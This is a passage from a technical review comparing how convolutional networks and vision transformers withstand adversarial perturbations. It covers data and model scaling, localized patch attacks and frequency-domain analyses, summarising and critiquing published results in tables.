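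Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B both have built-in locality, which is consistent with the idea that locality helps in adversarial training. But they also share other properties that ViT-B/16 lacks, such as smaller initial patches and a feature grid that shrinks from stage to stage. With a convolutional stem and Singh and colleagues' recipe, ViT-B reaches 54.66%, so it can close most of the gap while keeping global attention.

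### More data, larger networks and longer training

RobustBench lists WideResNet-70-16 often enough to show how far one architecture can improve. These are some of its CIFAR-10 results.

| Year | Additional training images | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | None | 57.14 |
| 2020 | Extra images, not synthetic | 65.87 |
| 2021 | 1 million synthetic | 64.20 |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic | 66.10 |
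| 2023 | 50 million synthetic, from a better generator | 70.69 |

The two results from 2020 come from the same paper, and the extra images add 8.7 points. The other rows also differ in training methods, so data does not explain all of the 13.6-point rise. The quality of the images seems to matter as well as their number, since the 2023 network did better than the best 2021 network with half as many synthetic images.

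Network size has a smaller but clear effect. In the 2021 paper that used 100 million synthetic images, robust accuracy was 58.50% for a PreActResNet-18 with about 11 million parameters, 63.38% for WideResNet-28-10 and 66.10% for WideResNet-70-16. The largest network scored 7.6 points higher than the smallest, with about 24 times as many parameters. A smaller network trained on more data can outperform a larger one. WideResNet-82-8 ranks above WideResNet-70-16 on the leaderboard with less than a third of the parameters, though their training recipes differ in more than data.

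Refining the architecture has helped much less at this level. Peng and colleagues redesigned WideResNet-70-16 according to their ablations and also trained it with 50 million synthetic images. It reached 71.07%, 0.38 points more than the standard version. The same ideas helped an adversarially trained ResNet-50 more, so architecture may matter less when the training recipe is strong.

In the 2024 paper behind the leading CIFAR-10 entry, Bartoldson and colleagues studied scaling by training WideResNets of different sizes on large synthetic datasets. Robustness rose with both size and data, and better synthetic images made training more efficient, according to *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025). But robustness was projected to level off near 90%, well above the leaderboard's 73.71%, partly because some perturbations at this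 radius change a small picture so much that people misclassify it too. Since all the networks were WideResNets, the results don't show whether another family would improve faster.

Wu and colleagues report comparable figures for transformers on CIFAR-10. Switching from ViT-B/2 to the larger ViT-L/2 raised robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.17%, and training ViT-B/2 three times as long raised it to 72.52%. Training ViT-L/2 for five times the original number of epochs gave the 74.97% that beats the leaderboard. The computation required is another reason to distrust a comparison of best results, because Wu and colleagues used a cluster of Google's TPU chips, which few groups could afford just to try an architecture.

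The largest gain on ImageNet also came from scale. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, adversarially trained a vision transformer with about a billion parameters on more than a billion web images. To reduce computation, they first trained on images of 112 by 112 pixels with one-step attacks, and then briefly at full resolution with three-step attacks. In a test with ViT-B/16, the smaller images cut computation by three quarters and lowered robust accuracy by only two points. The large transformer reached 71.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, 11.4 points above the previous record. The RobustBench table does not include this result either. The work focused on transformers, so it is unclear how much a convolutional network would gain from the same approach.

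Zimmerli and colleagues estimated the effects of data and size across families instead, using 36 networks trained on anywhere from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures. With $x$ as the number of training pictures, the average success rate of their attacks, in percent, followed

$$\mathrm{ASR} = 55.53 - 3.16\,\log_{10} x.$$

By this formula, ten times as much data lowered the success rate by about three points, and ten times as many parameters lowered it by 13.4. Increasing the data across the whole range, from 1.2 million to 22 billion pictures, would lower it by about 13 points, roughly as much as a tenfold increase in parameters. The two effects are hard to separate, however, because networks trained on more data also tended to be larger (the correlation was 0.59).

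These numbers do not carry over to RobustBench. Most of the networks had no adversarial training, and the attacks included geometric masks, inserted objects, noise and changes of style, with no limit on the size of the change and no use of gradients. Zimmerli and colleagues conclude that data quality, architecture and training objectives matter more than scale, but they did not vary architecture while holding the other factors fixed. Their best evidence for architecture is that Swin-L did well after training on ImageNet alone, which they attribute to the architecture and the training procedure together.

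## Attacks confined to a small patch of the image

In the RobustBench tracks, an attacker may change every pixel, but only slightly. In an adversarial patch attack, the attacker may change only the pixels in one small region, but can give them any values. People can usually see the patch, as they would a printed sticker on a road sign.

Many of the tests use a patch of 16 by 16 pixels on a 224-by-224 image. This is one of the 196 squares into which the vision transformer divides the image, or about 0.5% of the area. Changing all 768 of the patch's colour values by the full range gives an $L_2$ size of 27.7, compared with 6.1 for changing every colour value in the image by 4/255.

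A patch is not especially powerful against a single neuron that adds up the whole image. Pushing 768 mid-range values to 0 or 1 changes the sum by up to 384 times the average weight, while shifting every value in the image by one grey level changes it by 590 times the average weight. The damage a patch does therefore depends on how the network combines different regions of the image.

### One token against 195 others

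Self-attention combines regions with weights that it computes by a softmax. Suppose one token's score exceeds those of 195 others, all equal, by $s$. Leaving out the class token, its weight is

$$w(s) = \frac{e^s}{e^s + 195},$$

which is about 0.5% for $s=0$, 43% for $s=5$ and 94% for $s=8$. A patch whose key matches many queries can take over many updates at once.

Training seems to make such gaps easier to reach. In *Give Me Your Attention*, Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues (2022) measured the largest factor by which the query and key matrices together can stretch a token. In the first layer of ViT-B, it was about 0.8 before training and 61 afterwards. This factor doesn't predict vulnerability by itself, since it was 175 in DeiT-B, which resisted their patches better.

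Global average pooling fixes the weights instead. ResNet-50 averages a grid of 7 by 7 positions, so each position has a weight of 1/49, or about 2%, but the size of its activation isn't fixed. If the other 48 activations are equal, the attacked one must be about 37 times as large to make up 43% of the total, and about 750 times as large to make up 94%. A patch can therefore dominate the average, but its share doesn't grow exponentially as it does in a softmax. A patch can also affect several of the 49 positions, because the windows of successive convolutional layers overlap.

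A capsule network would limit a patch's influence in yet another way. Dynamic routing normalizes each primary capsule's weights separately, so a capsule under the patch can't directly take weight away from capsules elsewhere. Whether this helps is unknown, because none of the patch studies discussed here attacked a capsule network.

### Natural corruption and adversarial patches

In *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021) compared DeiT-small with ResNet50 and DeiT-tiny with ResNet18. They trained the ResNets with exactly the DeiT recipe. DeiT-small reached 79.85% clean accuracy and ResNet50 reached 78.79%.

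One test applied 15 kinds of natural corruption, such as noise, to randomly chosen squares at the highest severity. The other used adversarial patches that each covered exactly one square. The table gives fooling rates, the percentage of images that a network got wrong out of those that both networks in the pair had originally classified correctly.

| Network | 32 corrupted squares | 96 | 160 | All 196 | 1 adversarial patch | 2 | 3 | 4 |
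|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 3.7 | 18.2 | 43.4 | 49.8 | 30.6 | 59.3 | 77.1 | 87.2 |
| DeiT-small | 1.8 | 7.4 | 22.1 | 38.9 | 61.5 | 95.4 | 99.9 | 100 |
| ResNet18 | 6.8 | 31.6 | 56.4 | 61.3 | 39.4 | 73.8 | 90.0 | 96.1 |
| DeiT-tiny | 6.4 | 14.6 | 35.8 | 55.9 | 63.3 | 95.8 | 99.9 | 100 |

In every column, the transformers were more robust to natural corruption but less robust to adversarial patches. With half the image corrupted, DeiT-small made fewer than half as many errors as ResNet50, but a single adversarial patch fooled it twice as often.

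Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. A naturally corrupted square rarely matches the other tokens' queries, so the transformer gives it little weight and relies on the rest of the image. But an attacker can adjust a patch until the transformer gives it more weight, which leaves less for the real object. A ResNet processes a corrupted square much like any other.

Their attention maps and gradient maps both fit this explanation. The gradient maps show where a small change to the image would most affect the correct class's score. The patch accounted for 1.98% of the total gradient on DeiT-small, about four times its share of the image's area, and 0.42% on ResNet50, slightly less than its share.

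Better evidence comes from other architectures that Gu and colleagues trained. MLP-Mixer cuts the image into squares but has no attention, and one patch fooled its base version only 31.36% of the time, close to the rate for ResNet50. So cutting the image into squares is not enough to cause the weakness. Swin, which restricts attention to local windows, was about as robust as the convolutional networks. Shao and colleagues had found Swin far more fragile than ViT against faint changes to the whole image, so restricting attention may help against patches but not against those changes. However, *Random Position Adversarial Patch for Vision Transformers* (2023) reports high success rates against both ViT and Swin with patches covering about 10% of the image, wherever they are placed.

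Gu and colleagues also divided the attention scores by a constant greater than 1 before the softmax. With a constant of 2, the leading token's lead in the example above falls from 8 to 4, and its weight falls from 94% to 22%. This smoothing made DeiT more robust to patches and rarely reduced its clean accuracy. Their attack did not target the attention scores, and the benefit might be smaller under one that did.

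In *Filtered-ViT*, Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025) build a median filter into the transformer to try to suppress the patch itself. Their network kept 46.3% accuracy under four patches, each covering 1% of the image, compared with 79.8% on clean images. Such filters can also obstruct gradient attacks, so an attack better adapted to the filter might lower the 46.3% accuracy.

Normalization, like attention, can affect how vulnerable a network is to patch attacks. On CIFAR-10, Gu and colleagues added group normalization to a ResNet18 that already used weight standardization, which rescales the kernels. The fooling rate rose from 51.3% to 71.1%, while clean accuracy barely changed. That 20-point difference between two convolutional networks is about two thirds of the gap between ResNet50 and DeiT-small.

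### Number, density and strength

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Patch-Fool*, designed an attack for transformers that looks for an influential square and tries to draw the model's attention to it. For ResNets, they used the gradient to choose the square. They attacked official checkpoints, so the training recipes differed. The table shows robust accuracy, in percent, for attackers with different capabilities. Clean accuracy was 79.53% for DeiT-S and 76.15% for ResNet-50.

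| Permitted change | DeiT-S | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One square, each value by up to 8/255 | 66.83 | 51.16 |
| One square, up to 32/255 | 45.83 | 35.18 |
| One square, up to 128/255 | 14.50 | 24.64 |
| One square, any values | 6.25 | 24.00 |
| Two squares, any values | 0.20 | 6.65 |
| Four squares, any values | 0.00 | 1.04 |
| 0.05% of the pixels, all in one square | 68.99 | 57.01 |
| 0.5% of the pixels, all in one square | 7.89 | 24.00 |
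| 0.5% of the pixels, in up to 16 squares | 1.44 | 1.24 |
| 0.5% of the pixels, anywhere | 3.57 | 0.16 |

Weak or scattered changes harm ResNet-50 more than DeiT-S, while strong, concentrated changes harm DeiT-S more. When 0.5% of the pixels (about 250) are changed, which model is more robust depends on whether those pixels fill one square or are spread across the image. The ranking also depends on the number of squares. At a perturbation strength of 32/255, DeiT-S is more robust by over ten points with one square, but less robust by 0.64% to 2.44% with four.

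This pattern is consistent with the softmax example. A weak change may raise a token's score too little to matter, but a strong one can give that token most of the weight. Spreading the same number of altered pixels over many squares leaves each token mostly intact.

Some of the numbers come from imperfect attacks. When the attacker could change only 0.05% of the pixels, ResNet-50 kept 38.54% accuracy if the changed pixels had to lie within at most 32 squares, but 49.20% if they could lie anywhere. Every perturbation allowed under the 32-square limit is also allowed without it, so the unrestricted attack missed successful perturbations for at least a tenth of the images. The large differences in the table would probably remain without errors of this size, but the small ones may not.

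The gap between larger networks was also much narrower. With one square and the same attack on the classification loss, DeiT-B kept 22.12% and ResNet-152 kept 22.64%. Adding the attention term to the attack lowered DeiT-B to 18.95%. With two squares and no attention term, the gap was wider, with DeiT-B at 1.32% and ResNet-152 at 7.41%.

Gu and colleagues obtained a different ranking for faint patches. When they limited changes to 8/255 within one square, they fooled DeiT-small on 4.1% of images and ResNet-50 on 2.9%. In Fu and colleagues' test at the same strength, ResNet-50 lost 25 points of accuracy. Both groups tested the same ResNet architecture, but they used differently trained versions and chose the square's position differently. Either difference could account for the disagreement.

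### Position and the search for it

Lovisotto and colleagues found that ordinary attacks may underestimate how vulnerable transformers are, because small changes to the attention scores barely alter the weights once the softmax has saturated. In the transformers they examined, the gradient through the attention weights was typically about 20 times smaller than the gradient through the values. An ordinary attack therefore treats the weights as almost fixed and mainly alters the information each token passes on. This is a mild form of gradient masking, similar to the suspected effect of routing in capsule networks.

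Their own attack also optimizes the patch to increase the attention it receives, measured before the softmax. They placed one 16-by-16-pixel patch at a fixed position in each of 1,000 ImageNet pictures. The robust accuracies below are percentages. "384" marks a network that takes 384-pixel images, of which the patch covers 0.17%.

| Network | Clean | Corner, ordinary attack | Corner, attention attack | Centre, strongest attack listed |
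|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 80.6 | 49.0 | – | 31.1 |
| ViT-B | 85.0 | 3.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| ViT-B-384 | 86.4 | 13.2 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| DeiT-B | 82.0 | 16.8 | 13.1 | 11.7 |

ViT-B was far weaker than ResNet50 even under the ordinary attack, so the gap doesn't depend on the attention term. Patch size matters a great deal. With patches of 8 by 8 pixels, a quarter of the full-sized patch's area, ViT-B kept 50.1%, about what ResNet50 kept with the full-sized one in the corner.

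The clearest evidence that a patch can do its damage through a single token comes from DETR, an object detector that feeds the output of a convolutional network into a transformer. Lovisotto and colleagues attacked one version with a patch covering less than 0.64% of the image, which cut the standard detection score from 54.4 to 2.1. When they replaced the one token they had targeted with its value from the unpatched image, the score recovered to 48.9. After an ordinary attack, the same replacement raised the score only from 31.8 to 33.4.

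Moving the patch from the corner to the centre lowered ResNet50's score by 18 points but barely affected the transformers. Gu and colleagues found the same pattern. Central patches still worked best on ResNets when the objects were in the corners, so the pattern did not come from photographers putting their subjects in the middle. They suggest that central pixels influence more of a ResNet's neurons, whereas a transformer's token can interact with all others from any position. Locality thus protects a convolutional network more against patches near the edge than against patches in the middle.

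A transformer is sensitive to where the patch falls relative to its grid of squares. When Gu and colleagues placed the patch at random, so that it usually overlapped several squares, the fooling rate for DeiT-small fell from 61.5% to 47.9%, which was still higher than ResNet50's.

Most of the gap disappears when the attacker can choose the best position for the patch. Croce and Hein tried patches all over the image, both on and off the grid, and refined the most promising fifth. One 16-by-16 patch left DeiT-S with 0.0% accuracy, ResNet-50 with 1.2% and XCiT-S, a transformer that also contains convolutions, with 4.1%. Fu and colleagues had reported 24.00% for ResNet-50, so most of its apparent advantage there probably came from a poorly chosen patch position. Croce and Hein also reduced DeiT-B to 0% with the patch fixed in the corner and no attention term, while Lovisotto and colleagues had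 reduced it only to 13.1%.

These results are compatible with those of Gu and colleagues. If a patch at a typical position fools ResNet50 on about a third of images, an attacker who can try hundreds of positions will nearly always find one that works. Convolutional networks are harder to fool with a patch at a given position, but both families are vulnerable when the attacker can choose where to put it.

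### Texture patches and augmentation

Bai and colleagues, who had matched DeiT-S and ResNet-50 for size and clean accuracy, found the transformer, DeiT-S, much more robust in a different patch test. Their attack pastes in pieces from a fixed collection of textures instead of choosing every pixel freely. With four patches covering up to 10% of the image, DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%.

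DeiT-S had trained with strong augmentation and ResNet-50 without it, so Bai and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with each combination.

| ResNet-50 trained with | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under texture patches (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No strong augmentation | 76.9 | 19.7 |
| RandAug | 77.5 | 24.3 |
| Mixup | 75.9 | 31.5 |
| CutMix | 77.2 | 49.1 |
| CutMix and RandAug | 76.7 | 52.4 |
| CutMix and Mixup | 77.1 | 39.8 |
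| All three | 76.4 | 48.6 |

CutMix alone raised ResNet-50 slightly above DeiT-S, and adding RandAug gave it a lead of nearly five points. With ten patches, the lead was 5.6 points (34.5% against 28.9%). CutMix probably helps because training on its pasted pictures teaches the network not to base its answer on one foreign region. With all three augmentations, the set used to train DeiT-S, the two networks were within a point of each other. Bai and colleagues did not train a DeiT-S without CutMix, so their results don't show whether the transformer depends on it as much.

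Augmentation reverses the ranking within this test, but Gu and colleagues used the same augmentation for their ResNets and transformers, so it can't explain why they found ResNets more robust to patches. The design of the attack explains that difference better. A texture patch covers much more of the image, yet it leaves DeiT-S with nearly half its accuracy, while one freely computed patch on a single square left 6.25% in Fu and colleagues' test. Textures from a fixed collection are probably less able to capture attention, and so resemble the natural corruptions that transformers are good at ignoring.

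*Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers* (2021) reports that both transformers and convolutional networks became much more vulnerable to attacks, including a patch that works across many images, when trained on stylized pictures instead of ordinary ones. Stylizing replaces an object's natural texture but keeps its shape.

Adversarial training changes the ranking again. Croce and Hein repeated their search on networks trained only against faint changes of 4/255 to the whole image. Under the patch attack, ConvNeXt-T had the highest accuracy at 21.9%, followed by DeiT-S at 21.4%, XCiT-S at 18.7% and ResNet-50 at 14.5%. The ranking doesn't separate convolution from attention, since the highest and lowest scores both belong to convolutional networks.

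Fu and colleagues compared smaller networks after similar adversarial training. With one patch attacked, DeiT-Ti kept 22.48% accuracy and ResNet-18 kept 23.48%, a difference within sampling error for their 2,500 images. The gap had been almost nine points before adversarial training. With two patches attacked, ResNet-18 still led after adversarial training, by 11.58% to 6.25%.

### Patches made for other networks

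A small patch computed to fool one network rarely fools another. In Gu and colleagues' tests, a 16-by-16 patch computed on ResNet50 fooled DeiT-small 0.3% of the time, and one computed on DeiT-small fooled ResNet50 0.04% of the time.

Larger patches designed for many images are more effective, at least against convolutional networks. *ImageNet-Patch* (Pintor, Angioni and colleagues, 2022) published ten patches of 50 by 50 pixels, about 5% of the image, optimized on three convolutional networks together. *The Unseen Adversaries* (Kumar and Agarwal, 2026) applied these patches unchanged to ten networks. ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 82.7% to 60.9% and VGG-16's from 78.3% to 46.5%. ViT-B/16 fell only from 85.1% to 82.7%, and Swin-Tiny from 85.7% to 83.7%.

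Kumar and Agarwal infer from this that global attention makes networks more robust. But the patches were optimized on convolutional networks, the training recipes were not matched, and Swin-Tiny did just as well although its attention is local. Pintor and colleagues themselves describe such tests as only an approximate measure of robustness. A patch optimized for a different kind of network may affect a transformer little more than any other corrupted region would, and the white-box results show how much more damage a patch optimized for the transformer can do.

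Kumar and Agarwal also added noise to the patched images, which lowered ResNet-50's accuracy to 12.5% with one kind of noise and ViT-B/16's to 62.8%. They report no accuracies for noise without patches, so it isn't clear how much of the drop comes from the combination.

Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, tested realistic patches with creases like those in clothing on four versions of ViT-B/16 that decide whether a picture contains a person. The patches made the networks miss between 40.04% and 99.97% of the people. The network with the lowest rate was pre-trained on ImageNet-21K; the same design pre-trained on ordinary ImageNet missed 66.40%.

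Cools and colleagues conclude that adversarial patches transfer from convolutional networks to transformers. The technique, which other researchers had developed for convolutional person detectors, did transfer, but Cools and colleagues optimized a new patch for each transformer, so the success rates do not measure how well a finished patch transfers. The patches also covered 30% to 60% of the image during testing, enough to hide much of a person, so some of the misses may be due to the person being covered up. They leave a comparison with plain or random patches of the same size to future work.

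## Measurements of frequency sensitivity

A patch attack restricts where an attacker may change an image. Researchers can also restrict how fine the pattern of changes is, which lets them test a popular explanation of why undefended transformers resist very small perturbations better than convolutional networks do.

Any image is a sum of wave patterns, and a wave's spatial frequency is the number of times it repeats across the image. Low frequencies carry gradual changes, such as the contrast between sky and ground, and high frequencies carry sharp edges, fur and grain. The proposed explanation is that convolutional networks rely more on high frequencies and transformers more on low ones.

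The frequencies a network relies on could matter because natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. In *Interpreting Global Perturbation Robustness of Image Models using Axiomatic Spectral Importance Decomposition*, Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2024) divided an image's energy at each frequency by a perturbation's energy at that frequency, for several kinds of noise and for attacks including FGSM and PGD. Each perturbation was scaled to 10% of the image's energy. The ratio fell steeply as frequency rose. A small perturbation can therefore swamp an image's fine detail while barely altering its coarse shapes, so a network that relies on fine detail should be easier to fool.

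### Filtering the perturbation

Shao and colleagues tested this idea with the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which JPEG compression also uses. It turns one colour channel of $N \times N$ pixels into $N \times N$ coefficients,

$$c_{u,v} = a_u a_v \sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\sum_{j=0}^{N-1} x_{i,j}\,\cos\frac{\pi(2i+1)u}{2N}\,\cos\frac{\pi(2j+1)v}{2N},$$

where $a_u$ and $a_v$ are fixed scaling factors. Each coefficient gives the strength of one wave pattern, with $u$ half-waves from top to bottom and $v$ from left to right.

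They first ran 40-step PGD to the end. Then they transformed the finished perturbation, set every coefficient outside a chosen band to zero, and transformed the result back:

$$x' = x + \mathrm{IDCT}\!\left(\mathrm{DCT}(x_{\text{PGD}} - x)\odot M\right).$$

$M$ is 1 for the coefficients in the band and 0 for the rest. The low band was a 32 by 32 block of the 224 by 224 coefficients and held waves at least 14 pixels long. The high band was a 192 by 192 block. The table gives robust accuracy in percent at two radii.

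| Network | Low band, 0.001 | Low band, 0.01 | High band, 0.001 | High band, 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 71.9 | 55.8 | 66.3 | 33.4 |
| ViT-L/16 | 74.9 | 50.2 | 72.9 | 47.5 |
| ViT-B/16 fed by a ResNet-50 | 83.1 | 79.0 | 62.9 | 7.3 |
| ConvNeXt-S | 80.3 | 76.4 | 53.1 | 6.8 |
| ResNet50-32x4d | 75.0 | 59.0 | 47.7 | 3.3 |
| ResNet50-swsl | 78.2 | 71.6 | 45.3 | 2.2 |

Raising the radius of high-frequency perturbations from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers the accuracy of ResNet50-32x4d from 47.7% to 3.3%, but that of ViT-B/16 only from 66.3% to 33.4%. With low-frequency perturbations, the accuracy of each model falls by about 16 points over the same range. Shao and colleagues conclude that high-frequency perturbations are the main cause of convolutional networks' low robust accuracy. The transformer fed by a ResNet-50 behaves like a convolutional network in both frequency bands.

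The equal losses in the low band are specific to that pair. ViT-L/16 lost 24.7 points there, while ResNet50-swsl, a ResNet pre-trained on 940 million web images, lost 6.6 and ConvNeXt-S lost 3.9. (ConvNeXt-S's figure may come from a different attack, because the unfiltered results in its row match its AutoAttack scores rather than its PGD scores.) Larger low-frequency losses for transformers would also fit the hypothesis, but they would mean that low-frequency perturbations do harm transformers.

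The two bands also differ in size, with 2% of the coefficients in the low band and 73% in the high band. If a perturbation spread its energy evenly, the high band would contain 36 times as much of it, so greater damage from the high band doesn't by itself show that a network is more sensitive to high frequencies. About a quarter of the coefficients belong to neither band, and they seem to affect accuracy too. At a radius of 0.001, the two filtered perturbations together reduced ViT-B/16's accuracy by about 13 points, while the complete perturbation reduced it by 27.

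Comparing two networks within one band avoids the problem of unequal bands, but the filter still comes after the optimization. If PGD puts most of its changes to a ResNet's input at high frequencies, the high-band filter leaves that attack almost intact. If PGD spreads its changes to a transformer's input more evenly, the same filter removes much of the attack. The transformer's higher accuracy then shows that the ordinary perturbations against it depend less on high frequencies, but not that it would resist a perturbation optimized within the high band.

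There is direct evidence that filtering left some of these attacks weak. When the radius increased from 0.01 to 0.1, ResNet50-32x4d's accuracy under low-band perturbations rose from 59.0% to 61.5%. A larger radius allows every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so an attack optimized within the band could not have become weaker.

Shao and colleagues also report that accuracy under high-frequency perturbations correlates with overall robustness. Across the ten networks for which they filtered perturbations, the rank correlation between accuracy in the high band at 0.001 and accuracy under AutoAttack is 0.94. But the high-band perturbation is the ordinary perturbation with only a quarter of its coefficients removed, so the rankings would probably agree even if frequency played no causal role.

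Their pictures of the networks' first-layer features are even weaker evidence. The convolutional networks' feature maps show clear edges and lines, while ViT-B/16's barely show any. But to get maps of equal size, they enlarged the transformer's input eightfold in each direction, so each 16-by-16-pixel patch covered only about 2 by 2 pixels of the usual input, an area too small to contain much of an edge.

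### Filtering the image

Benz and colleagues filtered clean images and measured accuracy on them. When they removed high frequencies, convolutional networks lost accuracy faster than transformers did. When they removed low frequencies, transformers lost accuracy fastest. A ResNet-50 pre-trained on web images was more accurate than ViT-L/16 when the filter let most frequencies through, but less accurate when it kept only the lowest ones.

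This measures more directly what a network uses to recognize objects, and it doesn't depend on how well an attack works. It doesn't establish cause, though, because the networks were released checkpoints. Filtered images also look unlike anything in training, so augmentation with blurred or distorted pictures could change the result.

Removing bands one at a time can also miss how they work together. Luo and colleagues therefore borrowed the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The "players" are frequency bands, and the payoff $v(S)$ measures how much better the network predicts the label when the image contains only the bands in $S$. With just two bands, the share of the low one would be

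$$\psi_{\text{low}} = \tfrac12\,v(\text{low}) + \tfrac12\left[v(\text{low, high}) - v(\text{high})\right],$$

the average of what it contributes alone and what it adds to the high band. If $v(\text{low})=3$, $v(\text{high})=1$ and both together give 5, the low band gets 3.5 and the high band 1.5. They used more bands, summarized the shares in one score per network, and applied it to a wide range of pre-trained convolutional networks and transformers. Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, a doctoral thesis that went online in 2026, takes up the same method. It gives a better measure of reliance than a single filter, but comparing checkpoints with it still mixes architecture with training.

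### Phase and magnitude attacks

A Fourier transform describes each wave in an image by its magnitude (its strength) and its phase (where its peaks fall). Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*, suspected that ordinary attacks favour transformers because these attacks mostly add high-frequency noise. They built an attack that could multiply the magnitudes, shift the phases or change the pixels, and ran each version on two ResNets and several transformers.

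They measured attack strength by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) of the attacked image. A lower PSNR means a larger change. At 40 decibels the typical change to a pixel value is about 2.5 grey levels, and at 50 decibels it is about 0.8.

The pixel attack was most effective on the ResNets, while the phase attack was most effective on the original transformers and Swin-B. For perturbations large enough to succeed often, transformers matched or outperformed the ResNets under pixel attacks but did worse under phase and magnitude attacks. For smaller perturbations, above about 45 to 50 decibels, the original transformers and DeiT-S matched the ResNets under phase and magnitude attacks, and every transformer was more robust to pixel attacks. These results don't contradict those of Shao and colleagues, who found their largest gaps at still smaller perturbations (a change of 0.001 to every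 value corresponds to 60 decibels).

A phase attack is biased towards low frequencies, much as PGD is biased towards high ones, at least on convolutional networks. Shifting the phase of a wave with magnitude $m$ by an angle $\theta$ changes its coefficient by $2m\,|\sin(\theta/2)|$, so the attack can change weak waves only slightly. In natural images, these are mostly the high-frequency ones. The choice of attack therefore partly determines which architecture looks more robust.

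Kim and colleagues also restricted the phase attack to one frequency band during optimization, which avoids the main flaw of the filtered PGD test. Changing only the highest frequencies was the least effective option against ViT-B, but against ResNet50 it was more effective than changing all frequencies. This is probably the best attack-based evidence that the two networks are vulnerable at different frequencies.

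An attack that may change all frequencies can do everything a restricted attack can, so it should never be weaker. A pixel attack should likewise never be weaker than a phase attack, because the difference between an image and its phase-shifted version is itself a pixel perturbation. Where the phase attack beat the pixel attack on transformers, the pixel attack's optimizer must have missed perturbations that would have worked, so some of the transformers' apparent robustness to pixel attacks in this study comes from poor optimization. Kim and colleagues found that ViT-B's and Swin-B's internal features changed direction sharply along the path of a pixel attack but not along that of a phase attack, which may explain the optimizer's failure.

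They also combined the magnitudes of one image with the phases of another and checked which image's class each network chose. ViT-B chose the class of the phase image 33.92% of the time and ResNet50 only 2.04%. Both almost never chose the class of the magnitude image. Phase carries much of an image's layout, so this fits the idea that transformers attend more to overall shape. In another test, ViT-B kept 85.6% accuracy after losing 90% of every magnitude, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem, because scaling all the magnitudes equally only makes the picture ten times darker.

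Mondal and Jagtap summarize this work as showing that convolutional networks remain relatively stable under phase perturbations. That is true only by comparison, since the phase attack fooled every network nearly all the time when the change was large enough.

### Changing the architecture

Comparing checkpoints can't show that convolution causes the preference for high frequencies. In *Local Convolutions Cause an Implicit Bias towards High Frequency Adversarial Examples*, Ortega Caro, Ju and colleagues (2020) trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with all four combinations of locality and weight sharing. Ordinary convolutional networks have both properties, fully connected networks have neither, and locally connected networks have only locality. Full-width convolutional networks share weights but aren't local, because their kernels are as large as the image.

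In one experiment, researchers added a faint signal to every image that indicated its class, and confined this signal to low, medium or high frequencies. A network that can detect the signal should reach high test accuracy. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of networks with three hidden layers and no activation function. Without the signal, such networks reached at most about 41%.

| Network | Local | Shared weights | Low | Medium | High |
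|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Yes | Yes | 100 | 94.17 | 98.47 |
| Locally connected | Yes | No | 100 | 47.36 | 54.73 |
| Full-width convolutional | No | Yes | 100 | 39.80 | 40.97 |
| Fully connected | No | No | 100 | 46.37 | 41.21 |

Every network could use the low-frequency signal, but only those with both locality and weight sharing learned the high-frequency one easily. PGD perturbations also had more high-frequency energy for ordinary convolutional networks than for the other designs. On MNIST the designs did not differ, which Ortega Caro and colleagues attribute to the lack of useful high-frequency information in the digits.

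They explain the role of locality with the uncertainty principle of Fourier analysis, under which a filter cannot be narrow in both space and frequency. A kernel three pixels wide therefore responds to a broad range of frequencies, including high ones. They also try to prove that smaller kernels push a whole linear network towards high frequencies, but the proof has a gap. One step implies that stacking layers can never raise the share of low-frequency energy, but stacking two small blurring kernels does raise it. Small kernels make high-frequency features available without forcing a network to use them, so the argument depends on the experiments.

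The same researchers then compared a ResNet-18, stopped early at about 80% accuracy, with transformers of similar accuracy. The transformers' perturbations had more of their energy at low frequencies, and larger image patches lowered the frequencies further. The token embedding is a convolution, since it applies the same weights to every patch. When the researchers gave each patch its own embedding weights, the perturbations again shifted to lower frequencies.

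Ortega Caro and colleagues say that avoiding convolutions reduces the high-frequency bias but not the overall susceptibility to attacks. PGD with 1,000 steps at a radius of 8/255 succeeded at least 99.7% of the time against every network. However, undefended networks nearly always fail at that radius, so the test could not show an advantage. A radius of 0.001 would have been far more informative.

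### Changing the training

Training can change a network's frequency sensitivity while the architecture stays the same. Ortega Caro and colleagues tracked a ResNet-18 during training and found that its adversarial perturbations were large and mostly low-frequency at first, then became smaller and shifted to higher frequencies. They also cite earlier work in which adversarially trained networks had lower-frequency perturbations than ordinary ones. In both cases frequency and vulnerability change together, as the hypothesis predicts, but many other properties of the network change too.

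Luo and colleagues came closer to a controlled intervention by training a ResNet-18 on three versions of a small photograph dataset. The first was unaltered. In the second, the high frequencies were replaced with those of randomly chosen other images, so only the low frequencies matched the label. In the third, the low frequencies were replaced instead. The network reached high training accuracy on both altered versions. The one trained on high frequencies did much worse on new images, and the one trained on low frequencies was more robust to random Gaussian noise. So the same convolutional architecture can learn to rely on either band, and the band it relies on affects its robustness. But a network can tolerate Gaussian noise well and still fail against an adversarial attack.

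Pre-training data also matters. At PSNRs below 45 decibels, Kim and colleagues found that a ViT-B pre-trained on ImageNet-21K was more robust than one trained on ordinary ImageNet. At higher PSNRs, where perturbations are smaller, it was less robust, particularly under the pixel attack.

### Very large activations

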